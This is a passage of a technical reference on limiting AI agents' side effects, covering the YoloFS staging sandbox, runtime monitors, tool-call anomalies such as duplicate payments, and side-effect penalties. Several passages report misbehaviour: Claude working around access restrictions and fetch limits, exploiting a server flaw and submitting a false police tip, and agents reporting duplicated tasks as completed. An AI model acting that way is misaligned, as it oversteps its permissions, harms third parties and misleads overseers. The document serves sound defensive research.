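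2. When a program changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the real file alone. When a program deletes a file, YoloFS records only that the path is now empty.
3. If a program tries to use a path that the user's rules don't settle, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that path and operation.
4. After the command, YoloFS takes a *snapshot*, a record of the staged files at that moment. It gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, along with any access that it blocked.
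5. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
6. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit anything itself.

During the session, the agent's programs have to find the files as if the changes were real. YoloFS keeps a table, O, of the paths that have changed. A program that looks up the path p gets

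view(p) = O(p) if p is in the table, and base(p) otherwise,

where base(p) is whatever the real file system has at p. After "delete everything under ./build", later commands find an empty folder and can compile new files into it, while the real folder stays full. The user's review then lists the files that would disappear, so σ₁ and σ₂ look different even though the call was the same. This protection has a gap of its own. The commit works path by path, so it could presumably still delete a file that another program had put at the same path after the review.

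Each change also adds a line to a log, and a snapshot is a marker in that log. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the table by replaying the relevant lines. Ordinary file access uses only the current table, so it doesn't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched the speed of the ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

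The rules in step 3 apply to paths. For each path, the user can allow everything, forbid everything, allow only reading and running, allow those but be asked before each write, or be asked about every access. A path without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest folder above it. If the user doesn't answer a question in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The user can save an answer as a new rule, which covers that path whatever command reaches it. Codex, by contrast, offered a lasting rule for `sed -i` on any file.

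### Commands with hidden side effects

To test whether agents would use this information, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did unexpected damage. For example, a program meant to check code style also deleted source files. They ran Claude Code on each task with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and didn't prompt it to look for damage.

They also varied the command's *opacity*, meaning how hard it was to find out beforehand what the command would do. The table gives the results with YoloFS:

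| Where the damaging code was | Tasks | Agent undid the damage | Damage left staged for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script that a build file called | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more such steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without its source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With YoloFS, the agent corrected itself in 8 of the 11 tasks, and in the other 3 the real files were still intact when the user came to review. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other, after decompiling the program. Copilot also did the damage in 10 and asked in one. Gemini did it in 9 and failed to run the command in 2. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but its question showed the command but not the consequences, so Zhong and colleagues counted this as neither a success nor a failure.

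Self-correction was no rarer on more opaque tasks, though with two or three tasks at each level only a large difference would have shown. This is consistent with the agent judging by the list of changed files, which is as readable for a compiled program as for a script. The agents without YoloFS also failed on the readable scripts, in projects of 10 to 26 lines, so opacity can't explain their failures. They could have read the code first but mostly didn't. Newer models might read it more often, but that would not help with a compiled program they couldn't decipher.

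In all three uncorrected cases, the damage also looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment. In the other two, the agent read the overwritten settings files and considered the changes reasonable. A user might make the same mistake, so the experiment shows only that the user would have had the chance to reject these changes.

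### Routine tasks

The second experiment measured how often the agents interrupted the user. Each of its 112 tasks was one simple file operation, such as copying or deleting, inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. A program played the user and, whenever it could, chose to allow the action and not be asked again.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Interruptions per task |
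|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half without lowering its success rate. Interruptions fell from 0.8 per task to none for work inside the project, and from 1.1 to 0.9 outside it. Codex interrupted the user equally rarely, but it often ran a command twice, first in its sandbox and then outside it.

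The YoloFS figures include permission prompts but not the final review. If a user reviewed each of these small tasks separately, YoloFS would take more attention than Claude Code alone. It is more likely to save attention in a long session, where one review can cover hundreds of operations, although a long list of changes is also harder to read carefully.

### What staging cannot hold back

Discarding a staged change restores a file but can't undo a leak. If a program reads a password and sends it to a stranger, the file is unchanged, so the review has nothing to discard. YoloFS therefore has to ask the user or refuse before the read, which is the purpose of its path rules. Once the user allows the read, they have to rely on network limits to prevent a leak. Anthropic warns that a sandbox with any network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. Its proxy also allows or blocks a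 connection based on the host name the program supplies, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's provider.

YoloFS can't control actions on other systems either, such as a refund or an email, because it isn't running on the machines where they take effect. It also can't control writes by a database on the user's own computer if the database was already running when the agent started. The agent's command only sends the database a request, and the database writes directly to the real disk.

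### Writes that take effect later

A write made inside the sandbox can do harm outside it later, when another program reads the file. For example, an agent can change the command that `npm test` runs. If `npm test` is later run outside the sandbox, the changed command runs there too, with the user's full access.

Claude Code's sandbox refuses writes to certain files even in folders where the agent may otherwise write, including Claude Code's own settings, the shell's startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration. According to Anthropic, a command that could edit Claude Code's files could grant itself permissions or add a program for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a similar protection for shell configuration files, which applies whatever the user's settings. The code editor Zed protects Git's metadata even when the user has otherwise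 allowed writes everywhere.

Such a list can cover only files that the maker knows another program will trust. It can't include the project's own tests and build scripts, because changing those is often the agent's job. If the agent edits a build script inside the sandbox and the user runs it the next day in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with all of the user's privileges. Staging postpones this problem until the commit and lets the user read the change first, but the user still has to work out who will run the script and with what access.

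### What a monitor can enforce

Even the best-built sandbox would have some of these limits. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a policy. These monitors include firewalls and most operating system protection. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

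Let E be the set of all the runs a program could have, and let p(e) mean that the monitor accepts the run e. Schneider showed that a policy has to meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

1. *It judges each run separately.* The program satisfies the policy exactly when p(e) is true for every e in E.
2. *A violation is final.* If p is false for an unfinished run, it is false for every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope that a later step will put it right.
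3. *A violation shows up in finite time.* If p(e) is false, p is already false for some finite first part of e.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens, such as a write outside the project. A policy that something good must eventually happen is not a safety property. For example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can choose not to act.

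Schneider's main example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and the first read moves it to "file read", where it stops any attempt to send. A harness could use the same design to cut off the network once an agent has opened a confidential file.

The monitor still has to recognise every read and every send. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the policy's author has to find them all. With a shell tool, this is the same difficulty that text rules have. *Tether* (2026) includes a policy against uploading a file that the agent copied from a particular data file and has not rewritten since. The policy can refer to copying and writing directly if the agent has a separate tool for each, but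 with a general shell tool each event is a command string, and the policy only approximates what its author intended. A monitor in the kernel has an easier task, because every command that opens a file has to make much the same request to the kernel.

#### Why information flow falls outside

A ban on leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose that three programs each read a salary, which is either high or low, and then publish one word:

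| Program | If the salary is high | If the salary is low |
|---|---|---|
| A | Publishes "yes" | Publishes "yes" |
| B | Publishes "no" | Publishes "no" |
| C | Publishes "yes" | Publishes "no" |

Only C reveals anything about the salary. But C does the same as A when the salary is high and the same as B when it is low, so a monitor that accepts every run of A and B must also accept every run of C. Whether a run leaks information depends on what the program would have published if the salary had been different, which a monitor can't observe by watching one run.

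In practice, monitors enforce a stricter policy that blocks some harmless behaviour along with leaks. Schneider's ban on sending after reading is one such policy, and it would stop A and B as well as C. Under it, an agent couldn't read a public instruction file and then download a package. Limiting the network to a few approved hosts is less restrictive, but it still allows leaks to those hosts.

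#### Monitors that change what happens

In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a monitor, the edit automaton, that can suppress or insert single actions as well as stop the program. This lets it enforce some policies that fail Schneider's second condition. Suppose that a program may delete a file only if it then writes a replacement. Once the program deletes the file, the run breaks the policy, but writing the replacement next would repair the violation. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to forbid the deletion. An edit automaton can hold the deletion back until the program tries to write the replacement and then carry out both, so the file is kept if the replacement never comes.

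YoloFS uses the same method, except that a person decides which of the held changes to carry out. The method works only if the program can continue while the real action is held back. This is possible with files because YoloFS can show later commands the disk as it would be with the changes applied. It is much harder with a payment whose confirmation number the agent needs for its next step. An edit automaton also still monitors only one run, so it cannot enforce the ban on leaks.

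*What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 paper on runtime safety for agents, extends this line of work to tool calls. It studies a gate with limited memory that rules on each call before it runs and lets the agent continue after a refusal.

All these monitors can prevent only what they control. Schneider's example is a policy that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and work out exactly which policies remain enforceable. In σ₄, a monitor in the kernel, at least, can prevent the agent's deletion. If the other program runs outside the sandbox, the monitor may only be able to observe it replacing the folder.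 The monitor can still save the release, but only if it notices the replacement in time to refuse the deletion.

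## Effects that reach other people and other systems

YoloFS can't hold back an invoice payment or an email, and the harness can track these effects only through replies from somebody else's computer. If a reply is lost, the harness may be unable to determine whether the call took effect. Other people may also see the effect and act on it before the agent finishes its task. The effect often can't be undone, since a shop can refuse a refund and an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

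### What happened and what the harness observed

Trofimov and Novikov analyse these problems in the study that included the census of MCP annotations. Their *effect history* records events in the world, such as attempts and the effects they produced, separately from the harness's observation of each attempt, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" describes only the harness's information, because the payment itself either went through or didn't.

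A *logical operation* is something the agent wants done once, such as paying an invoice, though it may take several attempts. *Compensation* is a later action meant to cancel an earlier effect, such as a refund. The calls belong to a workflow, which ends when the harness commits it (accepts it as complete) or aborts it. An effect survives if it happened and nothing cancelled it. The history is correct if the surviving effects fit how the workflow ended.

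Suppose that an agent pays an invoice and the acknowledgement gets lost:

| Step | Event | The harness's observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attempt a₁ reaches the payment service, which pays the invoice | None yet |
| 2 | The network loses the acknowledgement | a₁ unknown |
| 3 | The harness tries again; a₂ reaches the service, which pays a second time | a₁ unknown |
| 4 | The second acknowledgement arrives | a₁ unknown, a₂ confirmed |

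The harness would have the same observations if a₁ had never reached the service. In that case, trying again would have been right.

A workflow can also fail even when the harness receives the outcome of every call. Suppose an agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, and the total is €1,600. The workflow aborts and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid for a ticket they don't need. As with the two transfers that together exceeded a team's daily limit, each booking would have passed a budget check on its own. If the airline and the hotel had offered price quotes, the agent could have added up the cost before buying anything.

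### Eight ways for a workflow to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies, along with what a tool or its surroundings would have to provide to rule each one out:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One logical operation takes effect twice | The invoice above | A service that recognises a repeated operation |
| Missing effect | The workflow commits without an effect it needs | The harness assumes that an unacknowledged payment went through, but it didn't | A reliable way to learn the outcome |
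| Orphaned compensation | The harness compensates for an attempt without knowing its outcome | It requests a refund for a payment that may not exist | Learning the outcome first |
| Uncompensated residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | The non-refundable flight | A cancellation that works, or a way to hold the purchase |
| Premature effect | An effect that may not survive gets out too early | An agent sends a job offer, and a manager then rejects the hire | A preview or a temporary hold |
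| Contaminated speculation | A committed effect depends on one that doesn't survive | Invitations name a room, but the agent cancels the reservation | Tracking of dependencies between effects |
| Conflicting effects | Independent workflows change the same thing, and the result depends on their order | Two agents publish incompatible updates to one document | Something that puts the changes in order |
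| Phantom compensation | Somebody's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

The first three anomalies begin with an unknown outcome and differ in whether the harness then retries, continues or compensates. Blind compensation counts as an anomaly even if the refund turns out to be due, because the harness issued it without confirming the outcome. A premature effect is sometimes unavoidable. For example, an agent that negotiates for its user can't learn the other side's answer without making an offer.

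The list leaves out errors of judgement, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools with false labels. MCP's annotations express only the first capability in the last column, and only partly, because idempotentHint doesn't let the harness mark two requests as the same operation.

### Four limits over tools the harness can't see into

Better engineering of the harness can't remove all of these anomalies. Trofimov and Novikov give four limits:

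1. *An unknown outcome may stay unknown.* Suppose that a tool has no status lookup, no durable acknowledgement and no safe way to repeat a request. After an unacknowledged call, trying again risks a duplicate and committing risks a missing effect. Compensating risks an orphaned refund, and aborting without compensation risks residue. The harness can wait instead, but then the workflow may never end.
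2. *Irreversible conflicts have no general repair.* If two conflicting effects are both permanent, the harness can't undo them and apply them again in a better order. Something has to order them beforehand.
3. *Compensation doesn't reach other people's reactions.* The agent can withdraw an offer, but it can't withdraw what the supplier did in response.
4. *Several irreversible effects on different tools can't happen as one step.* If the harness crashes after the first, it may be unable to complete the second or undo the first. To prevent this, each tool would have to promise that it can act, then wait for a final instruction. Ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer this.

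They derive the limits informally from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

### Repeated writes

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves a result close to the first limit. Suppose a write times out at time t₀, repeating it would produce a second effect, and the service can't recognise repeats. The request either got lost or is still on its way and will take effect at t₀ + δ. Suppose also that new effects take up to λ to become visible to the agent.

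An agent that always finishes the task within time T in the first world must send the write again by t₀ + T. If

δ > T + λ,

everything the agent has observed by then is the same in both worlds. It therefore sends the write again in the second world too, and both requests take effect. Checking first doesn't help, because there is nothing yet to find.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a logical operation. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer.

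#### How often agents duplicate a write

Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Li's software made chosen writes fail in specific ways and counted duplicates from a ledger that the agents could not see. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate:

| Fault | Six frontier models, ordinary tools | Four models, ordinary tools | Same four, keys on every write |
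|---|---|---|---|
| The write took effect, but the acknowledgement got lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| The write took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way after the timeout | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

Keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across all the faults in the four-model test. These figures cover only runs in which a fault occurred, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate writes in ordinary use.

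The frontier models nearly always checked before retrying, which handles a lost acknowledgement but not a late request. In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so only a key sent with the first attempt can help.

Giving a model a way to check whether a write succeeded can even make duplicates more likely. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes that they could look up immediately, but only 13% of those they could not look up at all. They usually referred the problem to a human operator when they had no lookup. When they had one, they trusted its result and sent the write again, although the lookup could not show a request still in transit.

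Waiting before the check works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, it got 94% right, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

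Without keys, automatic retries by the harness cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the write before the model learned of any problem. The agents' reports were little help to users, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

#### What a key has to identify

Agents attached a key in 98% of runs when every write accepted one. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry. A harness could prevent these duplicates by assigning one key to each operation.

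A system that suppresses repeated requests has to decide which requests are the same operation. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give each request a key computed from the agent, the kind of action, its content and a time period. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifying writes by their content can suppress an intended repeat, such as a second deposit of the same amount.

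Preventing a duplicate also doesn't necessarily reveal whether the first attempt worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes a test in which a system kept its duplicate protection but did not look up outcomes after a crash. The system still suppressed duplicates, but the outcomes stayed uncertain. A workflow that prevents duplicate payments can therefore still commit without having made the payment.

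Some services refuse repeated writes even without a key. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) examines runs in which agents mishandled a failed write, mostly by sending it again. The application refused the repeat in 51% of these runs, and the write took effect a second time in 41%.

### Changing only the interface

Li's results suggest that a tool's design can matter more than the model using it. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tests this by changing the interface while keeping the task, underlying service, starting state, fault and model the same.

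Let h and h′ be two histories, Γ(h) what the interface reveals about h, and Safe(h) the set of next actions that are safe after h. The interface is ambiguous if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and Safe(h) ∩ Safe(h′) = ∅.

In the invoice example, h is the history in which the payment went through, and h′ is the one in which the request got lost. Both produce a timeout, but the agent must retry the payment after h′ and must not retry it after h. A status lookup fixes this by making Γ(h) and Γ(h′) different. An idempotency key leaves them the same but makes retrying safe in both.

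Three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the same tasks with weaker and stronger interfaces:

| What the stronger interface added | Fault | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against repeated effects | The service acted, but its response got lost | 56.9 points fewer duplicate effects |
| Conditions on each write | Data had changed, or somebody had withdrawn permission | 50.0 points fewer unsafe writes |
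| A check of the final state | The service reported the wrong outcome | 27.8 points fewer false final reports |

The second row covers the kind of stale approval that commit-time authorization also prevents. Refusing to act counted as correct in those cases because the requested change was no longer safe or permitted.

The benefit depended partly on the model. Checking the final state reduced false reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success. Protection against duplicates also helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than the other two. A better model can therefore make up for some missing interface protections, but it still can't distinguish two histories that look identical.

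Wang triggered the fault that each feature was meant to handle, mostly in synthetic services. The percentages therefore measure the features' effect when those faults occur, and the faults may be rare. A smaller test with a persistent database gave a similar result. The weaker interfaces allowed nine duplicates and three unsafe writes, and the stronger ones allowed none.

### Holding effects back or compensating for them

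If a service doesn't provide these features, a harness can still control when it sends each request. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a layer between the agent and its tools that treats effects according to whether it can delay or reverse them:

| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the workflow aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable booking | Atomix makes the booking | Atomix cancels it |
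| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Atomix stages the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email | Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix discards it |

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. Otherwise, it sends the email once the agent can add no more calls to the group and all earlier work on the same resources has finished.

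In a test with 500 emails that should not have been sent, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied only on compensation sent 400. In a parallel test with 500 valid emails, both systems sent all of them. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the invalid emails the wrong effect class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

In another test, of recovery on 30 online-shop tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or residue. Replaying from saved checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, but that method had sent 200 of the invalid emails. Six other methods each completed at most 7%.

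#### What Atomix assumes about tools

In Atomix, each tool needs an adapter, a small piece of code that specifies the kind of effect, the resources involved, an idempotency key and, if one exists, a way to compensate for the effect. Atomix relies on this information being correct and on every call that has effects passing through an adapter. It also relies on the program that coordinates the agents to report correctly when earlier work has finished.

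In the €1,500 example, the adapter would have to label the flight as irreversible so that Atomix could hold the purchase while an added check compared the total with the budget. But the agent would have no ticket number until Atomix released the purchase. If the adapter labelled the flight as reversible, Atomix would buy it immediately and then fail to cancel it.

A reversible effect is visible to the provider and others before the workflow commits, so someone may react to it before Atomix cancels it. If a workflow has several irreversible effects, Atomix sends them one after another and may have to stop partway. It then records which ones went out and which failed, so a person can deal with the result.

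Compensation needs the same care when an agent improvises it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* notes that compensation requires knowing which writes took effect, and reports that agents' unguided deletions during recovery caused harm.

#### Checking the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that releases nothing until the end of a task. The system makes local changes in a separate copy of the state, puts outward actions in an outbox, and tracks which results contributed to which later actions. Before committing, it checks everything together against the user's current request, the agent's current authority and the system's policy.

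In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading logs and notifying the team are both reasonable, but together they can leak the secret, since the summary may carry information from it even if it doesn't contain the key itself. Cordon can track the flow of information from the logs to the message and hold the message.

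Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Without protection, agents committed a forbidden effect in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect became permanent, and Cordon stopped all 45.

Cordon can roll back only local state. Once it releases a message or a payment, it can record what happened and support compensation, but it can't take the action back. Trofimov and Novikov note that its protection against duplicates depends on idempotent tools. They find that neither Atomix nor Cordon covers all eight anomalies or can control how outsiders react.

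### Unintended actions on real websites

An action can also be harmful when it happens exactly once and everyone learns the outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
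- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test on 18 July. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson also reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before submission.

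An unwanted form that arrives once and is promptly acknowledged fits none of the eight anomalies. An outbox could hold the form for review, but only if the harness recognised the action as a submission. When an agent operates a browser, it may submit a form with a click like any other.

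## Which consequences count as part of the action

When an agent clicks a button on a web page, the click may submit a form, and submitting the form may send the police a false tip. An effect policy must specify how far along such a chain it applies. Philosophers have long disagreed about where an action stops and its consequences begin. AI researchers had a related problem when they tried to describe the effects of actions in formal logic.

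### One flip of a switch

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) includes a much-discussed example that the philosopher first published in 1963. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions.

An action is intentional only *under a description*. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that was not a reason to alert the prowler. He therefore turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally, although on Davidson's view these were the same event.

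The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term *accordion effect* for the way we can describe what somebody did as only a finger movement, or extend the description to include one consequence after another. We can extend it only if the person did something intentionally. In Davidson's example, a naval officer presses a button to order tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, he would not count as the agent.

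Davidson reads Feinberg as letting the action itself grow to include an effect. Davidson thinks that only the description of the action grows to include it. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, she has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand, even if the king dies much later. An event that lasted until his death could not be the same event as a hand movement that ended before it. Davidson concludes that "We never do more than move our bodies ..."

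Alvin Goldman defended a rival view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). For Goldman, an act is a person's having a property at a time, such as the property of flipping a switch. Turning on the light is a different property and so a different act, which the flipping *generates*. One argument for this is that the man turned on the light by flipping the switch but did not flip the switch by turning on the light. If the two were one act, the "by" relation should hold in both directions or neither. Davidson's side can answer that "by" relates descriptions of the act. Paprzycka (2010) calls Davidson's position minimalism and Goldman's extreme maximalism, and lists several philosophers with positions in between.

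### A rule against alerting the prowler

Suppose that a rule forbids alerting the prowler and says nothing about switches.

| View | What the man did | What the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One action with four descriptions | The flip, because on this occasion it was the alerting |
| Goldman | Four acts | The alerting, but not the flip that generated it |
| Feinberg, as Davidson reads him | One action that can stretch as far as the prowler | The flip together with its effect, if the rule's author stretches the action that far |

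The man can comply only by leaving the switch alone, whichever philosopher is right. He also has to know about the prowler. A harness is in the same position, since it can stop the call but can't let the call through and remove one of its consequences.

The views differ more when another rule permits flipping the switch. On Goldman's view, the two rules don't conflict, because they concern different acts. On Davidson's view, one rule permits and the other forbids the same event, so the policy needs an order of precedence. Claude Code, for example, checks deny rules first. An approval, like an intention, seems to apply to an action under some descriptions and not others. The user in σ₄ approved emptying a build folder but not deleting the only copy of a release, and the call did both.

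Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether intention matters. The man broke the rule "never alert a prowler", but not "never intentionally alert a prowler". An effect policy, as defined at the start of this reference, ignores intention, which suits a harness that can't reliably determine what a model intended. The harness still has to apply the policy before all the descriptions of the call are known, just as nobody could have called the queen's hand movement a killing until the king died.

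### Preconditions and effects that nobody listed

Lists of preconditions and effects like those in STRIPS raise three difficulties. The best known is the *frame problem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes as the problem of representing an action's effects in logic without listing its many obvious non-effects. It has led philosophers to ask the wider question of whether anyone can limit, even in principle, the reasoning needed to work out an action's consequences.

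#### The qualification problem

The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. A backup requires a working disk and enough free space, but it can also fail because of a loose cable, an expired password or a flood. A policy that permits deletion after a backup has the same problem, since the deletion is safe only if the backup worked.

We can't always find the right account of what happened by assuming that nothing unusual occurred unless there is evidence for it, and choosing the account with the fewest abnormalities. Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* gives a counterexample. The problem also arises when an agent locks a file and then tries to delete it. We expect the lock to work and the deletion to fail. But if the lock fails for some unlikely reason, the deletion succeeds. Each account contains one failed action, so counting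 failures does not identify the right one.

Thielscher's remedy is to treat "this action can succeed" as a fact about the state, which is true at first by default and changes only if something causes it to. The lock causes the deletion to fail, but nothing in the story would cause the lock to fail, so the preferred account is the expected one, in which the lock works and the deletion fails.

#### The ramification problem

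The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Suppose that a lamp is lit exactly when two switches are both closed:

lit ↔ (closed₁ ∧ closed₂).

At first, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Somebody closes switch 1. The action's description lists only that direct effect, but for the formula to hold, either the lamp must light or switch 2 must open. Each possibility changes one additional fact, so a principle of changing as little as possible doesn't determine which one happens.

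One reply is to divide facts into primary ones, such as the positions of switches, and secondary ones, such as whether the lamp is on, and to change the secondary ones where possible. This gives the right answer here, but it fails if somebody adds a relay that opens switch 2 when a third switch closes, because the position of switch 2 can then be an indirect effect too.

Another reply adds causal rules that work in one direction. For example, closing switch 1 causes the lamp to light if switch 2 is closed, but no rule makes the lamp open a switch. Other researchers have developed languages for such reasoning, including the Event Calculus and Modular-E, which *Three problems in logic‐based knowledge representation* introduces without technical detail.

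A program with causal rules can infer that flipping the switch alerts the prowler, even though the description of flipping mentions no prowler. But somebody has to supply the rule that light alerts anyone watching the house and the fact that a prowler is there. The published replies explain how to reason correctly from such causal knowledge but don't provide it, and the maker of a tool usually lacks it.

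### Measuring change instead of listing effects

Around 2018, some researchers tried to avoid the list altogether in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box may forget to mention the vase in its path. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent changed the world more than the task required. Such a penalty needs a *baseline*, the state or action used for comparison, and a measure of how far the agent has departed from it.

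#### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base their measure on what the agent can still bring about. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there, and with discounting it falls as the number of steps grows. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and S the set of all states, the penalty is

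d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in S. The agent loses points for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

In a world with only two vases, each intact or broken, and no discounting, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline, where both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of those states, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty after the first breakage, so the agent has no reason to spare the second vase.

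This measure would distinguish two of the cases of "delete everything under ./build". In σ₁, a rebuild restores the compiled files, and few states become much harder to reach. In σ₄, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the release exists. But the formula sums over all possible states, which nobody could do for a real computer. Even in their small simulated worlds, Krakovna and colleagues approximated reachability using the states and transitions that the agent had encountered.

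#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer chooses N auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble anything people want. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With a₀ as the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

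P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where both sums run over the N functions, R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The division adjusts for scale and assumes positive rewards. If doing nothing would leave 10 and 6 points attainable under two auxiliary functions, and an action would leave 4 and 8, the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, which the scaling turns into 0.5λ.

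The absolute value makes gains count as well as losses, so the formula also discourages an agent from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't need. Turner and colleagues argue that if an agent preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals, it will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the designer wrote the wrong reward. The designer can then correct the mistake.

### Sushi, a vase and the choice of baseline

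Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines. The *starting state* is the world before the agent did anything. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent has to reach a goal nearby. When the starting state is the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a change the agent should have prevented. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and an attainable-utility measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

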